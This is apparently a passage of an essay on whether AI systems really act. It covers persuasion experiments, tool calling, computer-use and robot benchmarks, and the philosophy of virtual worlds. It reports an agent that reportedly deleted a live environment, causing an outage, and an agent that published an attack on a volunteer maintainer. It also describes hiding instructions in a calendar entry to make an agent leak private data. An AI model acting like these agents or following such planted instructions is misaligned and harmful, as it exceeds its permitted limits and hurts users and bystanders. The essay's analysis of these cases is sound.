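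If forecasts had no influence, 70% of the group would default, so the bank starts by predicting 70%, which means *θ* = 0.2. Because it acts on the forecast, the true figure becomes 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 74%. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and the true figure rises to 74.8%. Further retraining brings both figures towards 75%, where

*θ*ₛ = *μ* / (1 − *ε*) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

The forecast is now exactly right, but partly because the bank has acted on it.

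A model can be stable without having the smallest loss. Here, the average squared error is lowest at *θ* = *μ* / (1 − 2*ε*) ≈ 0.333. The bank would then predict that 83.3% of the group will default, while 76.7% would. The forecast is too high, but it makes the outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, and about 17 more borrowers in every thousand would default than under the stable model. (The full example also has a low-risk group that mirrors this one, whose members would default slightly less often.) Choosing a model purely for its accuracy can therefore mean choosing one that pushes people towards predictable outcomes.

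Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes in the model don't change outcomes too much. Without these conditions, it can fail to converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps between successive models.

### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments on persuasion provide the best evidence of what chatbots can do with words alone. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

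Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information the AI systems gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in messages more than five times as long as the debaters'. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human-length messages sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

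The fourth experiment measured actions by letting each person give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The charity received more money because of what the model wrote, although a person had to decide to make each donation.

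Most of the effects on people's minds didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on the opinions of those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, people made a new decision about donating, and the earlier conversation had no detectable influence on it. But the charity still had the money they gave the first time, so a brief change of mind can have a permanent effect if the person does something irreversible before it fades.

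People in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

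Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

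The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so its users may have heard much less argument. The result therefore doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion. Openness doesn't seem to put people off either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed, and telling them that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. Removing the facts did weaken it, and belief then fell by an average of only 3.8 points on a 100-point scale.

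Chatbots can also steer people towards bad choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two imaginary index funds, one clearly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30, and the influence was no weaker when people learned the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

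### Whose act it is

Many people would say that the donors gave the money and the investors chose the fund, and that the chatbot did neither. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that people favour free and deliberate human actions when they pick out the cause of an outcome. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether this holds when an AI is involved. Participants read a story about a theft from bank accounts and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the human and the AI had each caused it.

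When the human told the AI to hack the accounts and the AI did so, participants rated the human as the greater cause, with an average score of 82 to the AI's 62. They also rated the human as the greater cause when the AI told the human to do it, so giving the order didn't make the AI the main cause. The AI scored much higher when it chose to steal without being told to. It scored 80 to the human's 42 when the human had only asked for money, and 78 to the human's 48 when the AI had also set the goal itself.

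These ratings show how people think about causes, which may not be how they should. Still, there is a good reason to give weight to a human decision. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Someone who reads an accurate list of prices and then orders eggs has made their own decision.

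This reason is weaker when people can't judge what they read. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Moffatt didn't detect the chatbot's mistake either, and Rivers thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt's free decision to book didn't end the airline's responsibility. The claim depended on that decision, because without it there would have been no loss.

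On the opposing view, reliable influence is a form of action. If a system can get eggs by writing to a person as dependably as by sending a command to a shop, the person works much like an actuator. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the worry that an AI could convince humans to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own.

At present, an individual person is an unreliable actuator for a chatbot. In the investment experiment, the share of good choices changed by about 50 percentage points depending on which fund the chatbot promoted. If, for illustration, people chose the better fund 75% of the time when the chatbot promoted it and 25% of the time when it promoted the other, the chatbot's empowerment over one person's choice would be about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a command that always works.

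Influence that is unreliable on any one person can be reliable across a large group. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and moves 1% of them from one answer to the other. That changes the total by 10,000 people, whereas chance alone would typically change it by only about 500. The overall result would be nearly certain, even though nobody could say which users had changed their minds because of the chatbot.

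The chatbot would first have to reach a million people and hold their attention, and Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having large effects outside experiments. As an example of the difficulty, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one firm working for American political campaigns in 2026 sent over 3 million text messages and got about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages.

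Reliable influence isn't enough to count as acting, because a price tag also influences shoppers reliably, and few people would say that it acts. Unlike a price tag, a chatbot can respond to the customer. If the customer objects that the eggs are too expensive, it can offer a smaller carton or another argument, and then respond to the next objection. The customer's replies complete the feedback loop that Franklin and Graesser require of an agent. A chatbot that displays one recommendation and stops is much closer to the price tag, even if the recommendation is very effective.

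The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because buying and persuading are different acts. If a shop assistant talks a customer into buying eggs, the purchase is the customer's own decision, but the assistant has still persuaded the customer. Similarly, a chatbot that adapts its arguments until the customer orders has changed its environment by communicating, even though it hasn't bought anything. The distinction is harder to draw when the customer approves every suggestion without reading it, because the customer then hardly makes a decision, and it is close to true that the chatbot ordered the eggs.

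## How a program manipulates digital and physical objects

A program connected to a shop can order eggs itself, without persuading a person to do it. But if the program is a language model, it produces only text, and other software has to turn that text into an order.

### From text to an order

The usual way to do this is a *tool call*, which is structured text that the surrounding software carries out as a command. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe essentially the same loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. For example, a `place_order` tool might take an item and a quantity. When a customer asks for eggs, the model can write a call to `place_order` with the inputs "eggs" and "1".

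The surrounding software can check the request before running it. OpenAI's "strict" setting ensures that requests have the right form, so a quantity can't be "a few". According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, developers can also set a policy for some tools that pauses everything until a person approves the call. If the request passes, the software sends the order to the shop, which updates its stock and charges the customer. The software adds the result, such as a confirmation number, to the model's next input, and the model either makes another call or writes an ordinary answer.

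The developer's software can't always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the developer's software is notified of them.

The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the code that runs in between. `place_order` could write to a test database and return an invented confirmation number, and the model could receive exactly the same text as it would for a real order.

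Anthropic's guide attributes actions to the software that carries them out. The model "never runs anything on its own", and although it can describe an action such as sending an email, only a tool can perform it. But we say that people who order eggs online bought them, even though they don't run anything on the shop's servers either. They click a button, and the browser, the shop and the bank do the rest.

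Like Davidson's queen, who had done her part once she had poured the poison, the model has done its part once it has written the request. If the software rejects the request, the model has at most tried to place an order. If the shop accepts it, the model placed an order by writing the request, and there is no need to pick a later step as the moment of action.

Whether an action should be attributed to the model depends on who made the decisions behind it. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool and which one. But developers can also force it to call a particular tool, and OpenAI advises them not to ask the model for inputs that the software already has. In OpenAI's example, a refund tool takes no inputs because the code supplies the order number. If a developer did both, the system would issue a refund regardless of how the model assessed the customer's complaint, and it would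 be odd to attribute that refund to the model. If the model can choose freely among tools and nobody approves its calls, most of what matters about an order comes from the model. As with empowerment, the answer also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

### Files, rows and balances

A program can only manipulate something that lasts and can be changed. A file stays on the disk after the program that wrote it has stopped, and another program can rename, edit or delete it. Similarly, a row in a shop's order table still represents the same order after a clerk corrects the address. By contrast, if a program adds up a bill and discards the total, there is no total left to change.

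An account balance is a stranger object. When a customer pays, one number goes down and another goes up, but nothing has to travel between the accounts. These numbers are worth something because banks and shops honour them, so editing a private copy of the ledger doesn't change anyone's balance. A program can spend the $31.43 even though philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a digital object is.

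Programmers have a rough vocabulary for what can happen to such objects. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has four labels that developers can attach to a tool. They cover whether the tool changes anything, whether its changes destroy things or only add to them, whether it is safe to repeat the same call, and whether the tool reaches outside entities. Applied to some invented tools for the egg-buying program, they might look like this:

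| Tool | Changes anything? | Destroys or adds? | Safe to repeat? | Reaches outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the shop's prices | No | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a saved shopping list | Yes | Destroys | Yes | No |
| Buy one carton | Yes | Adds an order | No | Yes |
| Email the shop | Yes | Adds a message | No | Yes |

The third label matters when something goes wrong partway through an action. Suppose the shop accepts an order but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The program can't distinguish this from an order that never reached the shop. If it tries again, the customer gets two cartons and pays $62.86. But deleting the same list twice does no further harm. A shop can make repeated orders safe too, by having the program attach a unique number to each order and ignoring any order whose number it has already received.

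The second label is easy to misread. Buying eggs and sending an email count as additions rather than destructive actions, but they can be much harder to undo than deleting a list that has a backup. Software that asked for confirmation only before "destructive" calls might therefore let the purchase through. The labels are also only hints. A developer can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files, and a model that used the tool would have deleted them, though not intentionally. Under the protocol, software should not trust labels from unknown sources.

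Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time, but the risk of a tool such as mailbox search depends on which other tools the model has. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent can easily be used to steal data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages out. Someone can then hide an instruction in a calendar entry, and the model may follow it and send out the private data.

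### Operating a screen

A model can also use a computer much as a person does. The software sends it a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a position to click or text to type. The software then performs the action and sends a new picture. Anthropic treats this as a tool call, but it is an unusually general one. Developers don't have to write a `place_order` tool, because the model can find that button in the picture, along with any others on the page, including ones they didn't anticipate. However, a slightly misplaced click may press the wrong button, such as "cancel".

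Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, studied where programs fail at computer tasks. OSWorld, an established test of computer use, checks only the final result. Dong's version divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original. Clicking mistakes and actions irrelevant to the current subgoal were among the main problems. Each task has about nine subgoals, and later ones depend on earlier ones. A program that completes each subgoal 97% of the time would complete all nine about 76% of the time, so occasional misplaced clicks are enough to make many tasks fail.

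Speed has improved along with accuracy. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the harder OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Scores depend heavily on how strictly tasks are marked. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), which requires every checkpoint to pass, lists Claude Fable 5.1 in first place on September 1 with 41.7%. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents still fell well short of people on long tasks in a test that researchers introduced on November 27, covering Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. In September, the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 69% on a set of business workflows from the software company Zapier.

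Companies now sell these abilities to consumers. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026, and OpenAI has started to measure how well its models run errands, such as filling a grocery cart or completing online forms. About 100 users wrote the tasks and the marking rules. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports an overall score of 80% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Making a purchase is a small step beyond filling a cart. OpenAI's developer guide already includes an example of a tool that sends email, and *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) discusses agents that place orders and carry out transactions. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from Britain's competition, financial, privacy and communications regulators, sets out how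 existing rules apply to personal agents.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

Four people told the *Financial Times* that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. To programmers, "environment" roughly means the software and settings that a service runs on. These were also Kiro's environment in the sense used for agents, because Kiro could act on them.

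Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, or set of permissions, which could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places the region in mainland China and records both accounts. Gardhouse and Oueslati call it a "regional outage", which makes the event sound much larger than it was.

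The two explanations are compatible. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, if it did, but not why it would do so when a smaller repair might have worked. In its reply, Amazon didn't address whether Kiro deleted anything. The company did introduce mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so another person reviews a request before it takes effect.

The argument resumed in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. This doesn't settle what happened in December, but on either account, a change to records in a computer system left customers without a service for hours.

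### The agent that published an attack

In February 2026, an agent harmed someone who had never chosen to use it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every new code contribution to involve a human who understands the change, as Shambaugh explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). An account called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run a language model with its own accounts and tools. Willison (2026) noted on February 12 that when Shambaugh closed the request, the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written. The post attacked Shambaugh by name in about 1,100 words. The agent later backtracked and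 apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

The agent needed no unusual abilities to publish the post. It used the command-line tool of GitHub, the site that hosts the project, for code, comments and blog posts. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward with a statement, which Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had kept the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine to protect personal data. The sandbox did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent had accounts it could use to publish to the whole internet. Whether a program is in a closed environment therefore depends on all its connections, not just on the machine it runs on.

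The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. These estimates come from the target of the attack, but some of the evidence is public. The agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into that stretch. This suggests that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out that someone sent it an instruction along the way.

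Even if nobody did, the operator had a part in what happened. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which in effect removed the approval step in advance. The agent was also instructed to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", although the operator claimed not to know when some of these lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file itself. It can be true both that the agent published the post and that the operator let it publish posts unsupervised.

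The post affected Shambaugh's reputation indirectly, through people who read and believed it. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site *Ars Technica* then covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and apologised. By then Shambaugh had spent hours writing a public reply to the original attack.

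### From images to movements

A robot can run on the same kind of loop, with the output driving motors. Some models produce the movements directly. For example, NVIDIA's GR00T N2 takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, and outputs joint movements, according to *Physical AI roundup* (2026). If the instruction is to put a carton in a crate, the model's output moves the arm a little, the camera shows the arm's new position, and the model uses that image to choose the next movement.

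General language models can also control robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several models control of robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Control ranged from commanding motors directly to giving high-level instructions. The more abstract the instruction, the more of the movement other software has to work out, so "the model picked up the carton" can mean that the model commanded the motors itself or that it gave an instruction that other software turned into movement.

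In the benchmark that Artificial Analysis released on November 25, 2026, nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. Scores included partial credit for unfinished tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. But none of them put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main obstacle. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms.

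Some of this weakness may lie in the software between the model and the motors. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve, in which OpenAI's Astra used physical arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and the time fell to 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so a robot's test results depend partly on its controls.

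Models built for robots can do more with physical objects. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), the company Physical Intelligence reported in February 2026 that its model pi06 had run a laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners autonomously 92% of the time and had packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The 92% figure doesn't measure how much of the laundry was done correctly.

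### What can be undone

A deleted file is often the easiest loss to repair. If there is a backup, everything except the changes made since then can be restored. A service that depends on the file may be down until that happens. If Kiro did delete an environment, recreating it restored the service, but only after 13 hours of downtime.

A payment is harder to take back because the shop or the bank has to agree to a refund, which is a second payment in the opposite direction. If the shop refunds the $31.43, the customer has the money back, though both transactions stay on record. If the shop refuses, or if the recipient was a thief who has moved the money on, the customer may be unable to recover it. Gardhouse and Oueslati warn that some orders and transactions are impossible to undo, and that an agent may have no clear "safe state" to return to.

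A broken object is gone, though its owner can sometimes buy another. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis gave its nine models a simulated dish and told them it was fragile. Seven, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once. The testers could restore the dish by resetting the scene, which the owner of a real kitchen can't do.

But some digital acts are harder to reverse than physical ones. A robot that puts a carton of eggs in the wrong crate can usually move it back, but a program that emails a customer's address to the wrong person can't make that person forget it. Similarly, the agent in Shambaugh's case could have deleted its post in a moment, but people had already read it and taken sides.

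## Whether actions in virtual worlds are real actions

In the closed game, the egg-buying program outputs "buy one carton", and its character gains eggs and loses coins. Nobody can eat the eggs or spend the coins outside the game. One could say that the program bought something, that it bought something only in a story, or that it only changed a few numbers in a computer's memory. Philosophers have defended versions of all three views, though usually with human players in mind.

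### Virtual apples and virtual money

Philip Brey (2014), in *The Physical and Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, argues that the common view that things in virtual worlds aren't real confuses two claims, that these things don't exist and that they aren't the things they simulate. A virtual apple exists as a virtual apple, just as a clay apple exists as a clay apple, but neither is an apple. An apple must have mass and a certain physical composition, and a virtual apple has neither, so it only simulates an apple.

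Some virtual things are real examples of what they imitate. If a virtual orchestra plays Bach's Toccata and Fugue in D minor, the speakers produce real sound, so Brey counts this as a real performance. A circle on a screen is a real circle, because the definition of a circle doesn't mention weight. Money used to consist of coins and notes, but it can also exist as a number on a card, so it never had to be physical.

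Brey uses the philosopher John Searle's account of social facts to explain which things can be real in a virtual world. There would be snow near the top of Mount Everest even if no humans existed, but a dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money. Searle calls facts of the second kind institutional, and they depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, a piece of carved wood (X) counts as a king (Y) in a game of chess (C).

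A screwdriver has to be able to drive screws, whatever people agree about it, so a virtual screwdriver is only a simulation. But a chess king doesn't need any physical abilities. If the players lose it, they can use a bottle cap, and a picture on a screen works just as well. A virtual chess game can therefore be a real chess game. Brey says that buying, voting, owning and promising in a virtual world can also be real.

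Brey adds that an institutional object in a virtual world is real only if it belongs to an institution in the real world. Virtual money, for example, is real money only if its owner can transfer it to a bank account or make real purchases with it. This condition seems too strict. Suppose thousands of people play an online game and trade with coins that nobody can exchange for dollars. They save and lend these coins and argue about debts. By Searle's formula, the coins count as money among these players, who are real people.

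A better question might be who accepts the coins. In a single-player game, the shopkeeper "accepts" a coin only in the sense that a line of code subtracts it. In the online game, other people accept it and make plans that depend on it. Brey recognises that such cases can be unclear, and uses the term "existential uncertainty" when something clearly has a status in the virtual world but may not have it outside.

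### Effects inside and outside a game

A virtual action can have effects both inside and outside the virtual world. The philosopher Søraker, whose terms Brey adopts, calls these *intravirtual* and *extravirtual* effects. If a player's character kills a zombie and the kill wins an online tournament, the zombie's death is an intravirtual effect and the win is an extravirtual one.

Brey claims that a virtual act is a real act when we describe it by its effects outside the virtual world. As in Davidson's example of flipping a light switch, a player has done one thing that has several true descriptions. "Winning the tournament" describes a real act, while "killing a zombie" doesn't. Similarly, a player who kills another player's character hasn't killed anyone but may really have angered the other player.

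The effects can be institutional, like the win, or physical, which for Brey includes effects on people's minds. A virtual torch can light up a real room by brightening the screen, and a sudden movement in a game can make another player blink. But some acts need physical contact or tools, so nobody can hug a person or bake a cake through a virtual act. Hugging might become possible with equipment that senses a player's movements and applies force to another player's body.

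This account works well in John's case because it explains how a player can do something real to him without doing what the game depicts. It is less useful as a test of whether an action is real at all. Nearly everything a player does changes the picture on a screen, so nearly every virtual act would count as real under some trivial description, such as "brightening the lower left corner". The account is more useful for finding out which descriptions of an act are true.

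Brey's account of events inside the virtual world also has a gap. A virtual crate exists as a virtual crate, so one would expect lifting it to really occur as a virtual lifting. Yet Brey writes that we shouldn't understand intravirtual effects as really occurring. He may mean only that nobody has lifted a real crate. If he means that nothing was lifted in any sense, it is hard to see why virtual objects would exist when virtual events don't.

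### Virtual objects as digital objects

David Chalmers (2018) argues in *The Virtual and the Real* that virtual objects and events are real. On this view, called *virtual digitalism*, a virtual object is a digital object, roughly a data structure in a computer. Events in virtual worlds are mostly digital events that really take place. When a character lifts a virtual crate, some data change, and that change is the virtual lifting.

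*Virtual Realism* (Beisbart, 2019) sets out two of the arguments that virtual objects are digital objects. The first is that virtual objects seem to cause things. A virtual cat, for example, can knock over a virtual vase and make a player laugh. Digital objects in the computer actually have these powers, so the cat must be a digital object. The second argument is that we perceive virtual objects, and what we perceive is what causes our perception. Digital objects cause our perception of the cat, so the cat must again be a digital object.

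Beisbart objects that the first argument assumes that there is a virtual cat with causal powers, which an opponent would deny. The second has a similar problem, because it assumes that a player perceives a cat-like object rather than just an image. The arguments therefore show what virtual objects would have to be if they existed, but give an opponent little reason to accept that they exist.

Chalmers answers the objection that a virtual apple can't be red or round if it is a data structure. He says the apple is *virtually* red, meaning that it produces experiences of red in the normal conditions for virtual reality, such as through a working headset. Declos's *Virtual properties* defends this idea and extends it to actions, which can be defined by what they do in the virtual world. In a game, "A kills B" might mean that A inflicts at least a certain number of damage points on B, and "A gives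 *x* to B" might mean that *x* moves from A's inventory to B's.

By the same method, a purchase in a game might be a pair of transfers, with eggs moving one way and coins the other. This is a real change, and it affects what the character can do afterwards, but that doesn't settle whether it is a purchase. Chalmers holds that a virtual calculator that calculates is a real calculator, but that a virtual flower isn't an ordinary flower. In The New World's *Finding meaning in the virtual world*, he says an online shop is as real as a physical one because it is an institution that helps to structure people's lives. A shop in a closed game doesn't do that for anyone, so one can accept virtual digitalism and still deny that the program has bought anything in the ordinary sense.

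### Make-believe with real props

Fictionalists think virtual objects belong to a game of make-believe. The best-known version comes from Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, who rely on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. In Walton's example, which Beisbart describes, children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps count as bears. If there are about 30 stumps, it is true in the game that there are about 30 bears. The stumps are *props*, real objects that determine what is true in the fiction, but there are no bears and nothing bear-like except the stumps.

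McDonnell and Wildman hold that the props in a video game are things like images, sounds and vibrations. When a virtual fist appears to hit a virtual face, they say, the real causal interactions are between pieces of code that determine which images to display, and the player who sees those images imagines a punch.

One advantage of this theory is that it posits fewer kinds of thing. Beisbart points out that if a virtual cat is a real digital object, so is every galaxy that astronomers simulate, and every idealised particle in the simulation. The lack of a headset or interaction doesn't seem to be enough reason to exclude these. Even a program that estimates an area by picking random points might count as creating virtual pebbles, since one can picture it as someone throwing pebbles. It would be odd if the pebbles came into existence because a programmer started to think of the calculation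 that way. But the strength of this objection depends on how much one dislikes positing extra objects, and someone who already believes in data structures may not mind calling some of them virtual galaxies.

Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, takes a position between these two and calls virtual objects "half-real". A virtual calculator can add, but nobody can hold down papers with it, spread marmalade with it or change its battery. Its designers chose which features of a calculator to implement, and the rest are fiction. Juul also describes a programming tutorial in which a player shoots targets with a laser. The program checks only whether the player has clicked and is looking at the target. A weak real laser emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons per second, roughly 3,000 times the number of calculations that a 2018 computer could do in a second, even by a generous estimate.

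This is a good reason to ask which parts of an action a game implements. In one game, buying eggs might lower the character's coins, reduce the shop's stock and raise the price for the next customer. In another, a picture of eggs might appear in a basket. Designers could call both "buying eggs", but the first game implements more of the action. An action can still be real when details are left out, just as a bank customer's payments are real even though the bank's records omit nearly everything about the customer.

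### Chalmers's answer and two later critics

Chalmers (2019), in *The Virtual as the Digital*, replied to these critics mainly by explaining in more detail what digital objects are. The data for a virtual cat may move around in a computer's memory, so it isn't obvious that the cat is one lasting object. But a wave also lasts while the water in it changes. Several computers may also store copies of the same cat, so Chalmers allows a single digital object to exist in several duplicate data structures at once.

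Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, thinks that this allowance leads to a contradiction. Suppose two people are playing a shooting game on separate computers over a slow connection. The first player's character shoots the second player's character. Before the second player's computer receives this update, the second character shoots back. For a moment, the second character is dead on one computer and alive on the other. If both copies fully realise the same object, that object is both virtually dead and not virtually dead.

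A defender of digitalism could say that the character is dead relative to the first computer and alive relative to the second. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell us who won. Banks can have the same problem when two copies of a ledger briefly disagree, and they need a rule about which copy counts. The game's designers or players also have to decide who won, which supports Fraser's general point that virtual facts depend on people as well as data.

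In the game *Super Mario Bros*, Mario gets taller when he touches a mushroom. Even if the program did this by replacing one data structure with a completely different one, players would still say that Mario had grown, because that is the story. If the story were that Mario's taller twin replaced him, the same data and pictures would show two characters. The data alone don't determine whether Mario grew or was replaced.

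Fraser also criticises fictionalism. Suppose a player switches off the monitor and speakers but keeps holding the button that makes a character walk forward, unaware that there is a trapdoor ahead. When the picture comes back, the character is lying dead in a hole. The character seems to have fallen at a particular moment, although there were no images or sounds at the time to guide anyone's imagination.

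Fraser admits to having no independent argument for someone who doesn't share this intuition. But the case is ordinary for software. A program can play a game all night by exchanging data with it, without displaying anything. A log may later show that the character bought eggs at 3:12 and fell down a hole at 3:15. It would be strange to insist that there was no fact about whether these events happened until someone read the log.

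Fictionalists can accept this if they count processes in the hardware as props, an option Beisbart mentions. In the children's game where stumps count as bears, a stump behind a bush is a bear even if nobody has found it. Fraser replies that if the data determine what happened, there is little reason to keep calling it fictional. The two sides then agree about the data and their effects, and disagree mostly about what to call them. Beisbart likewise concludes that Chalmers's realism isn't far from a kind of fictionalism.

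Fraser proposes that virtual objects are social objects. Data make up a virtual object, but facts about its design and use explain why those data make up that object. People don't have to think about each object for it to be a social object. A pound coin that falls behind a sofa is still a pound coin, even if everyone has forgotten it. Ludlow (2020) goes further in *The Social Furniture of Virtual Worlds*, arguing that data structures are themselves social objects and that many virtual objects don't depend on data structures.

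*The Virtual isn't Real* (Champagne, 2024) rejects the whole attempt to treat virtual things as real. Two of its arguments are that the non-virtual world is older than any machine and that it will outlast every machine. Both claims are surely true, but they don't show that actions in virtual worlds are unreal, since a shop can sell someone eggs without lasting forever.

A better argument, from Champagne, is that when one game character appears to hit another, the computer produces both the blow and the injury, and the blow doesn't cause the injury, just as two houses can both get electricity from the city without either getting it from the other. This is true of a cartoon, where an artist can draw the injury without the blow. It is less convincing for an interactive game, where the computer typically uses the record of the blow to calculate the injury. If the player hadn't pressed the button,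 the second character wouldn't have been injured. A customer's payment to a shop also goes through a bank's computer, and we still say that the customer paid the shop.

Champagne's strongest argument is that a person in a headset may see a perfect steak, but their body still needs energy, which data can't supply. This shows that virtual food isn't food. But Brey already accepts this about virtual apples, and Chalmers can accept it too, because digitalism doesn't imply that virtual food feeds anyone. The argument leaves open whether a person can spend money, make a promise or win at chess in a virtual world, since these actions don't depend on nourishing a body.

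### When no person stands behind the character

All of this assumes a human player. Brey defines actions as intentional behaviour by persons, and a virtual action as one that a user initiates. Players often talk in the first person about what their characters do. In an example from *Virtual Selves*, a quadriplegic player whose character can run may report, "I ran all the way." There is a person for "I" to refer to, even though such remarks are probably make-believe.

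By Brey's definition, no virtual action takes place if a program controls the character. This seems to show a limit of the definition more than a fact about programs. If a program kills John's character in an online game, John may be just as angry as if a person had done it. The distinction between intravirtual and extravirtual effects doesn't depend on who caused them, so one can keep the distinction without requiring a human user.

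An institution's rules can reimpose the requirement. If a tournament is open only to people, a program's kill doesn't count as winning, even if it looks the same on the screen as a person's. In Searle's formula, being human is then part of C, the context. Another tournament could admit programs. Whether a program can perform an institutional act therefore depends partly on what the people who run the institution accept.

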